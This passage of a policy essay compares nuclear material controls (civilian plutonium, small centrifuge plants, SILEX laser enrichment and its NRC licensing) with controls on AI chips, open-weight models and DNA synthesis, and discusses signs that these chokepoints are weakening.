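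Critics have good arguments against the offer. No American reactor runs on plutonium fuel today (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*), so the companies would first have to design both the fuel and the reactors. The 19.7 tonnes amounts to about 2,500 significant quantities, and every extra factory and journey makes it harder to guard. Lyman told the *Financial Times* that he did not trust the government to impose the right standards (Wilkins, 2025, *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*). The offer also weakens the American position abroad, because American officials have told allies such as South Korea for almost fifty years that separating plutonium for fuel is unnecessary and dangerous.

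Disposal of weapon plutonium has stalled in Russia too. An agreement of 2000, revised in 2010, required the United States and Russia to dispose of 34 tonnes each. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025. France has said it will use plutonium and HEU from its retired warheads to build new ones if it needs them.

### Why the stock has not broken the control

Although the controls allow 379 tonnes of plutonium in civilian hands, there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a bomb's worth from these stores. None of the countries in the table has used its civilian plutonium to become a nuclear-armed state.

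Ownership explains most of this. Four of the five big owners already had the bomb, so civilian plutonium gave them nothing new. The exception is Japan, which has about a thousand significant quantities of plutonium on its own soil. Public opinion, reliance on American protection, and inspections hold it back. Its plants are among the most closely watched in the world, but the measurement errors there are still larger than a significant quantity. With that much plutonium and its industrial capacity, Japan could probably build a bomb quickly if it chose to. Control of the material does not prevent that, so other governments are relying on Japan's intentions.

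The plutonium has also become concentrated in fewer countries while the total has grown. Germany has reported none on its territory for five consecutive years, Belgium has less than 50 kg and Switzerland less than 2 kg. Cheap uranium helped, because few other governments could make an economic case for a reprocessing plant, and the United States pressed hard on those that tried. Guarding Sellafield costs much the same whether the store holds 100 tonnes or 140, but a store in a new country needs its own guards and inspectors and a trustworthy government.

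The case for plutonium as a civilian fuel can help a government that wants a bomb, as it did in India. India justified its first reprocessing plant by its plans for breeder reactors, and that plant separated the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The civilian stock of plutonium has been harmless so far because only a few cautious owners hold it. A large American programme to put plutonium into private reactors would give other governments a reason to ask for the same.

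### Chips and DNA, where ordinary use is the whole market

Conversion from HEU to LEU worked because physicists needed neutrons and hospitals needed an isotope, and LEU could provide both. AI developers and their customers, by contrast, want the same computation that makes the chips worth controlling.

Critics of strict compute controls argue that uranium is easier to regulate without intruding on ordinary people, because in bulk it has two main uses, making bombs and making electricity. Although electricity is a general-purpose technology, regulators can watch the power stations without watching everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so strict control over who owns them and what they run would, they say, intrude on people and businesses doing nothing dangerous and give a great deal of power to whoever ran the system. Nobody has found a technical way to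 identify only the dangerous computations and keep the rest private.

The usual reply is that only the most advanced chips need control. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI, so a rule could ignore phones, laptops and office servers. Few companies buy advanced chips by the thousand, and most of them already deal with regulators. This reply works well for tracking ownership but less well for tracking use, because a list of owners does not show what their chips are running.

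The reply also weakens over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A regulator who wanted to keep covering that capability would have to include much smaller clusters, which belong to many more people, so the privacy objection would grow.

Still, the critics' comparison with electricity suggests a partial answer. Most people who use AI never own an advanced chip. They send requests to a data centre, much as they get electricity from a distant power station, so controls could fall mainly on the data centres. Unlike electricity from a reactor, which carries none of the uranium's danger to the customer, a model's answers might help somebody make a weapon, so the operator has to monitor its customers as well as its chips. Users can run open-weight models themselves, with no operator to monitor them.

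Nvidia designed some slower chips for China that fell just under the American limits. A buyer could use them in place of faster chips for most ordinary work, much as LEU replaced highly enriched uranium. But the Los Alamos advice was that no quantity of uranium below 10% would make a weapon, while enough slow chips together can do the work of fast ones, using more electricity and engineering. Slower chips are therefore more like HALEU, where the risk depends on how much one owner has, and a rule for them would need a cap on quantity like the one American officials dropped.

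DNA offers more room for substitution. Ordinary research makes up practically the whole market, and most laboratories never need a sequence of concern. Some of those that do, such as groups testing antibodies, can work with pseudoviruses, harmless particles that carry one protein from a dangerous virus and cannot reproduce. Governments could pay for the safer material and keep a short list of laboratories that still need dangerous sequences, roughly as NNSA did for reactor operators. Some laboratories would stay on the list, since vaccine developers often need whole genes. With fewer legitimate orders for dangerous sequences, each remaining one would stand out more, and companies could refuse any from a laboratory not on the list. But the machines could still make those sequences, just as a plant that makes LEU can also make HEU, so a company that never checked the list could still fill the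 order.

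## Watching for cheaper routes: small centrifuge plants and laser enrichment

Export controls and inspections work best when a plant for making bomb material is large, expensive and hard to build. Scott Kemp, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the State Department on non-proliferation, argues that such a plant no longer has to be any of these. If he is right, most governments that want a bomb could already get around these controls. An American company now has permission to build a commercial plant that enriches uranium with lasers, a method some specialists think could make secret plants even easier to build.

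### From 44 acres to a school cafeteria

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant just big enough to supply one bomb a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces the passage. Kemp stated the wartime plant's output in a lecture at MIT in autumn 2025.

| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Small centrifuge plant |
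|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Space | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | Nearly three times as much as Detroit | One diesel generator |
| Output | About 20 bombs a year | One bomb a year |
| Cost | About $500 million at the time | As little as $20 million in 2014 |

The wartime plant made 20 times as much, so it is fairer to compare the two per bomb. Per bomb, Oak Ridge needed about 600 workers and cost some $330 million in 2014 prices. The small plant is therefore about 16 times cheaper, a large difference but much smaller than it first appears from the table.

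Other figures make $20 million look plausible. The plant that Centrus planned in Ohio would have cost about $920 for each SWU of yearly capacity. At that price, the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity a year would cost about $5 million, and a beginner with poor machines could easily pay four times as much. The plutonium route was far more expensive. In the 1960s, C. R. Henry estimated that an Nth country's plutonium plants would cost $60 million, or about $425 million in 2014 prices. The $20 million covers only the enrichment plant, and a government would also have to pay for converting the uranium and developing the weapon.

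Diffusion plants also held so much gas that an operator needed about a year to switch from making reactor fuel to making weapon-grade uranium. Kemp thinks the operator of a centrifuge plant could make the same switch in about a day, given some planning.

### Fourteen countries with few resources

Kemp's main evidence is the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the article, he said he had talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reviewed the article and counted 13 of 20 states that had built enrichment plants without outside help.

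The programmes took about two years on average to develop a machine good enough for a bomb plant. Australia's took about six years, the longest on record. It never employed more than six people at a time, none of whom had worked on centrifuges or uranium enrichment before. Kemp compares the engineering to three or four doctoral theses.

The US government ran its own trial around 1960. The Soviet Union had made a simple and reliable centrifuge with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, described it to American officials after his release, and the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia. The commission then paid Union Carbide, an industrial contractor, to build a faster version and link several machines into a cascade, partly to find out how easily other countries could do the same. Within 15 months, a team of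 no more than 15 people had learned to make every part and run a cascade at 80% efficiency, according to Kemp's account in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

Like the Livermore design experiment a few years later, this trial probably made the job look easier than it would be for a beginner. Union Carbide already ran the diffusion plants at Oak Ridge, so it had staff and workshops used to handling uranium gas. The Australian programme is better evidence about beginners, and it took about five times as long.

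Union Carbide's analysts also estimated how long other countries would need to produce HEU with centrifuges. They raised their estimates in 1964.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, working alone | 1964, knowing something of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
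| Little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

These estimates run from the start of work to producing HEU, while Kemp's two years covers only developing the machine, so the two do not conflict. Iran took twelve years with the Khan network's drawings, longer than the analysts expected even Cuba to take, but Iran had very few people on the project.

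Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. The simple centrifuge has not changed since the 1960s, while factories in developing countries have become much better. He thinks nearly every state could now make one without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He would still keep the controls, because they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and make things harder for badly run programmes. But he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the fears and ambitions that lead states to want a bomb, which he calls "the difficult business of politics".

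### Why so few states have used the route

Few bombs have come from such plants, which is surprising if nearly every state could build one. Ten states are usually listed as having sought a bomb since about 1970, and all but South Korea and Taiwan worked on centrifuges at some point. Only Pakistan used them to make its first bomb. India and North Korea used plutonium first, and South Africa enriched its uranium with its own process.

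One explanation is tacit knowledge. *The Less Apparent Component* (Dennis 2013) argues that a lack of it would probably not stop a secret weapons programme, but would make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. According to Kemp, Japan and Brazil still have trouble making centrifuges that last, and most of the large capacity Japan built has broken down. Such breakdowns are a serious problem for a company that needs its machines to run for decades, but matter much less to a government that needs them for a year or two.

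Kemp largely agrees with his critics that poor management is another explanation. He accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme. But he expects poor management to stop only a few future governments. Montgomery gives it more weight because the governments most likely to seek foreign help are often the least able to use it.

The strongest objection to Kemp is that many of the countries in his survey that built centrifuges with few resources, such as Australia, Italy and Sweden, had good engineers and no lasting wish for a bomb. Most of the states that badly wanted one bought centrifuge technology abroad. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the illicit centrifuge trade, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on foreign purchases. Kemp could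 answer that they bought because somebody was selling, and that the stolen designs were harder to build than a simple machine. Montgomery suggests that the buyers lacked confidence in their own industry. Jeffrey Lewis argued in a talk at the Wilson Center that until the mid-1990s most Western experts thought centrifuges too complex for developing countries, and the buyers may have shared that prejudice.

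There is good evidence that capable states can build centrifuges alone and that weaker states struggle even with help. There is very little evidence about what happens when a capable state decides to build a bomb and secretly makes simple centrifuges at home. South Korea or Turkey could do this in the future, and export controls would probably not stop either.

The controls would still slow such a state down. According to Jenkins, Kemp sees them as a hurdle, much as Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer warned in the 1940s that controls could only be temporary. Jenkins himself gives the NPT much of the credit for restraint. He counted nine members that had carried out secret nuclear work, or were suspected of it, and wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up well short of a bomb. That count makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because it leaves out North Korea, which was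 a member when it began its secret work.

Time to respond is useful only if someone detects the programme. Kemp calculates that outsiders took 16 years to discover Libya's centrifuge programme, 21 years for China's and 26 for North Korea's. The Soviet Union had been running centrifuge plants for 34 years before American intelligence officially concluded that it had them. American agencies discovered the Iranian and Libyan programmes through their purchases, by watching the people around Khan. A state that made everything at home would avoid both the controls and the method of detection that has worked best.

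3-D printing could help a state do that by making parts it would otherwise have to order. Montgomery doubts that it has made much difference so far. Printers struggle with large parts, engineers know less about the strength of printed metal, and using the machines well takes skill. Some of the metal powders are already under export control, so an order for them could alert investigators, as an order for aluminium tubes once did. Montgomery also cites a 2017 study that found no evidence that 3-D printing had raised the risk of proliferation. Printers have improved since then, so governments should repeat the study.

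### Separating uranium with light

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colours of light. Engineers can tune a laser to a colour that uranium-235 absorbs more readily, so the light changes atoms or molecules of that isotope and leaves most of the others alone. They then need a way to collect the changed atoms or molecules. In principle, this could separate the isotopes in far fewer steps than a centrifuge plant needs.

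According to the American Physical Society, research teams in more than twenty countries have worked on laser enrichment, and most gave up because of technical difficulties. The United States spent about $2 billion on a method that shone lasers through hot uranium vapour, and the company that had taken over the project cancelled it in 1999. France abandoned a similar project a few years later.

Two governments also tried laser enrichment in secret. The South Korean scientists who reached 77% in 2000 made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 10%. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. Iran admitted in 2003 that it had run a small laser enrichment plant and had already dismantled it. That plant also produced only tiny amounts. The South Korean case shows that a good laboratory can get close to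 weapon grade with lasers, but neither case suggests that anyone could do it on a useful scale.

The method now closest to commercial use is SILEX, from the Australian company Silex Systems. Silex Systems and Cameco, a large Canadian uranium producer, jointly own its American licensee, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE). CSIS's *SILEX* outlines the process. Uranium gas flows quickly through a chamber, where an infrared laser acts slightly more on the molecules that contain uranium-235. Those molecules then behave a little differently in the flow, so equipment further along can draw off slightly richer gas. Each pass enriches the gas only a little, so the operator repeats the process. The engineering details are secret.

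Because of that secrecy, outsiders have had to estimate what a weapon-maker could do with such a method. Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, modelled a process that he thought SILEX might resemble. He calculated the minimum laser performance required, then estimated the space, energy and skills needed to reach weapon-grade uranium. The model assumes an ideal cascade, with no losses from mixing gas at different enrichments, so a real plant would have to do more work. It also assumes that a builder can get good enough lasers, though many earlier projects failed because they could not.

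*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published in 2026 by the Washington security organisation NTI, cites a 2016 study, apparently Snyder's, which estimated that a laser plant making about 30 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, a little more than one significant quantity, could be smaller than a basketball court, or about 420 square metres. NTI contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. A small centrifuge plant is a better comparison, since nobody would build a commercial plant in order to hide it. In his lecture, Kemp put a centrifuge plant able to make 20 bombs a year at about 2,300 square metres, or 115 for each bomb. He must have had very good machines in mind, because he gave the number of centrifuges as 2,500, and that many of the type Libya ordered would make only about two bombs a year. Even so, the cafeteria plant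 with cruder machines is already small enough to hide, and it uses too little electricity to stand out.

Lasers might therefore make less difference to hiding a plant than the warnings imply, but they could matter more in other ways. Centrifuge builders need special steels and carbon fibre, which exporters watch closely, while powerful lasers and precision optics have many ordinary uses in factories, hospitals and laboratories. Inspectors also know what a centrifuge hall looks like but have little experience of laser plants. However, a laser plant of the SILEX type needs the same uranium gas as a centrifuge plant, so a secret programme would still need a conversion plant, and inspectors could still look for particles of enriched uranium.

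CSIS recommends tighter licensing of the lasers and optics, new detection methods, early sharing of designs with the IAEA and a new public assessment of the risk. NTI suggests similar export controls and wants states to report more of their laser work to the IAEA. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already lists equipment designed for laser enrichment and several kinds of laser, and the Additional Protocol already requires states to declare factories that make such systems. New reporting rules would therefore matter most in the 47 states under safeguards that have no protocol in force. NTI agrees that a secret laser plant would be hard to develop, and CSIS considers it beyond the ability of any terrorist group.

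### A petition and a licence

American licensing rules don't require anyone to assess whether a new enrichment method would help other countries build bombs. In November 2010 Francis Slakey of the American Physical Society petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, to require an assessment of proliferation risks from every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence. Slakey and Linda Cohen had argued in *Nature* that enrichment plants were becoming cheaper, and so small that satellites would hardly be able to find them. Slakey also pointed out that nearly every enrichment technology had been stolen at some point.

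The NRC refused in June 2013, replying in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that a company has no access to intelligence and could not write a useful assessment. It said judging foreign risks was the job of the State Department and other agencies, which had already assessed SILEX in 1999, before the technology moved from Australia to the United States. The NRC's own task was to make sure a plant guarded its material and its secrets.

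According to the American Physical Society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013), nearly 2,400 people, including members of Congress, had written in favour of the petition, and only one letter, from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, opposed it. GLE had already commissioned its own assessment but did not submit it to the NRC, which did not consider it.

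A company can describe which parts of its process a foreign buyer could get elsewhere and what a small copy of its plant would look like, though the NRC was right that it is badly placed to judge what Iran or North Korea might do. The State Department's review was also nearly ten years old when GLE applied for its first licence, and officials had written it before anyone knew whether SILEX would work on a large scale. The commissioners seem to have seen the problem. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013) records their instruction that staff periodically check whether the rules were strong enough for enrichment technologies the agency had never licensed.

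GLE got its first licence in September 2012, for a plant in North Carolina. Low uranium prices stalled the project, and the licence ended in January 2021. On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed a different plant, at Paducah in Kentucky. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the review took 16 months, half as long as past reviews of enrichment plants. The licence allows GLE to produce up to 6 million SWU a year and enrich uranium up to 8%. GLE plans to start with the depleted uranium stored at Paducah, which still contains some uranium-235.

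GLE has not yet made a final decision to invest. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, puts the project's cost at $1.76 billion and the target for commercial production at 2030. At its full size of 6 million SWU a year, the plant could supply nearly half of the 12.7 million SWU that American reactor operators bought in 2025. If $1.76 billion pays for the full plant, each SWU of yearly capacity would cost about $290, roughly a third of the price at the planned Ohio centrifuge plant. Projects of this kind often cost more than planned, and NTI calls this one a "multibillion-dollar" plant.

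The 8% limit is well below 20%, so the product is LEU. By the method used earlier for 4.5% fuel, about 84% of the enrichment work needed to make weapon-grade uranium is done at 8%, compared with 76% at 4.5%. The extra progress hardly matters in the United States, which has plenty of HEU. It would matter if reactors in other countries began using 8% fuel and their governments wanted plants to make it.

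A commercial success at Paducah would also show every other government that laser enrichment works, after decades when the record suggested otherwise. Knowing this would help a competitor even if GLE kept all its drawings secret. Governments could then justify their own laser research as a search for cheaper fuel, and the NPT allows peaceful enrichment research under inspection.

### What would show that the chokepoint is weakening

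Many states have been able to build simple centrifuges for about fifty years, so the existence of a cheaper route doesn't by itself show that controls are failing. It would be a stronger sign of failure if states that want a bomb began using that route, or if the evidence that usually exposes them became scarce.

| Sign to watch for | What it would mean | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
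| A state makes HEU in centrifuges it built without foreign parts or designs | Kemp is right about states that want a bomb, as well as those that don't | No clear public case since 1970 |
| Outsiders find a plant only after it has made a bomb's worth of HEU | Warning comes too late for other governments to act | Kangson in North Korea may be one |
| Exporters drop centrifuge goods from control lists because so many firms make them | Suppliers can no longer tell a suspicious order from an ordinary one | The Nuclear Suppliers Group's experts discuss such removals |
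| GLE or a rival runs a laser plant at a competitive price | Other governments have a reason to copy it | Licensed, with no investment decision |
| Countries without power reactors start laser research on uranium | Laser work is becoming a cover for a weapons option | No public count exists |

The second sign is the most serious, because it would mean both the controls and the search for secret plants had failed. It is also the slowest to appear, since the public may learn about such a plant many years later. The control lists are the easiest to check, because the group publishes each new version.

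### Copying a trained model

Anyone who steals a bomb design still has to make the material, and each extra bomb takes about another 5,400 SWU, however good the centrifuges are. With a trained AI model, one developer pays for the computing power once, and if the developer publishes the model as an open-weight file, everyone else can download it without repeating the training.

The copy still needs chips to run on, but not many. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte of memory, which fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. At about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the hardware costs about $280,000, and users can rent it by the hour. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, but a small group with a harmful project would not need that much.

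Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the gap at roughly three months. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, governments might have only about that long to prepare for an open-weight model with the same ability, which nobody could withdraw.

That estimate describes general ability, and an open-weight model might be further behind, or level, on a particular dangerous task. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap to the true frontier is longer than three months, and their developers may discover a danger before the public sees it.

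Waiting for better algorithms saves much less than downloading. At the sixfold yearly improvement estimated earlier, three months of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a third:

1 − 6^(−0.25) ≈ 0.36

Somebody who downloads a model avoids the whole cost of training it, including the remaining two-thirds that somebody training from scratch would still have to pay. In the near term, then, publishing models weakens chip controls more than algorithmic progress does.

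It also leaves something to control. Very few companies can train a model near the frontier, and even fewer publish one, so the gap depends on decisions by a handful of firms. Governments could ask those firms to test models for specific dangers before publishing them, though a rule in one country would not bind developers in another. Such a rule would also have drawbacks, because researchers use open-weight models to study how AI works, and companies and governments use them to avoid depending on a few American suppliers, just as governments want their own enrichment plants so they don't have to rely on foreign fuel.

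Chip controls can affect the gap indirectly, because the companies that publish the models need chips to train them. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals lose access to rented Nvidia chips and the gap grows from three months towards a year, the controls are working. If the gap stays the same, either the chips are still getting through or the developers no longer need as many. Anyone can track the gap, because companies release new models every few months and outside researchers test them.

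### Making DNA on the bench

DNA screening depends on a company seeing the order. Benchtop synthesisers, machines about the size of a large printer, let a laboratory make its own DNA from a typed-in sequence. Scientists like them because they get their DNA the next day and keep their unpublished work private. The machines on sale mostly make short strands, and assembling these into a working gene takes more skill and time, so many laboratories still order longer pieces from a company. As the machines become more reliable with long sequences, fewer orders will reach companies that screen them.

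The owner of a cheaper centrifuge plant still has to find uranium and do all the separative work. A benchtop DNA synthesizer, by contrast, uses ordinary chemicals, so raw materials are no obstacle, and the person who wants the sequence also makes it.

Screening could be built into DNA synthesisers. The American framework of 2024 asked manufacturers to check who was buying the machines and to include software that could recognise sequences of concern. A machine that blocked dangerous sequences would still let its owner make any others. Similarly, in the nuclear trade, plants in France and the United States use Urenco's centrifuge technology under "black box" rules, which let operators run the machines without learning how to make them.

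Such a rule would work only while few firms make the machines and all of them follow it. Few firms make them today, so they are easier to regulate than the scattered companies that sell DNA. But the framework was a condition of federal research money, and officials have missed the deadline for replacing it. The software would also need updates as the lists of dangerous sequences change, so a machine that never went online would gradually become outdated. And an owner who keeps the machine in a private room has more time to tamper with it than a customer has to fool a company's staff.

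Regulators could watch how long a piece of DNA new machines can make reliably, how many firms sell the machines, and what share of the machines have working screening. If the machines can make a whole gene before screening is standard on them, buyers will be able to bypass the companies that check DNA orders today, even if those companies check every order perfectly.
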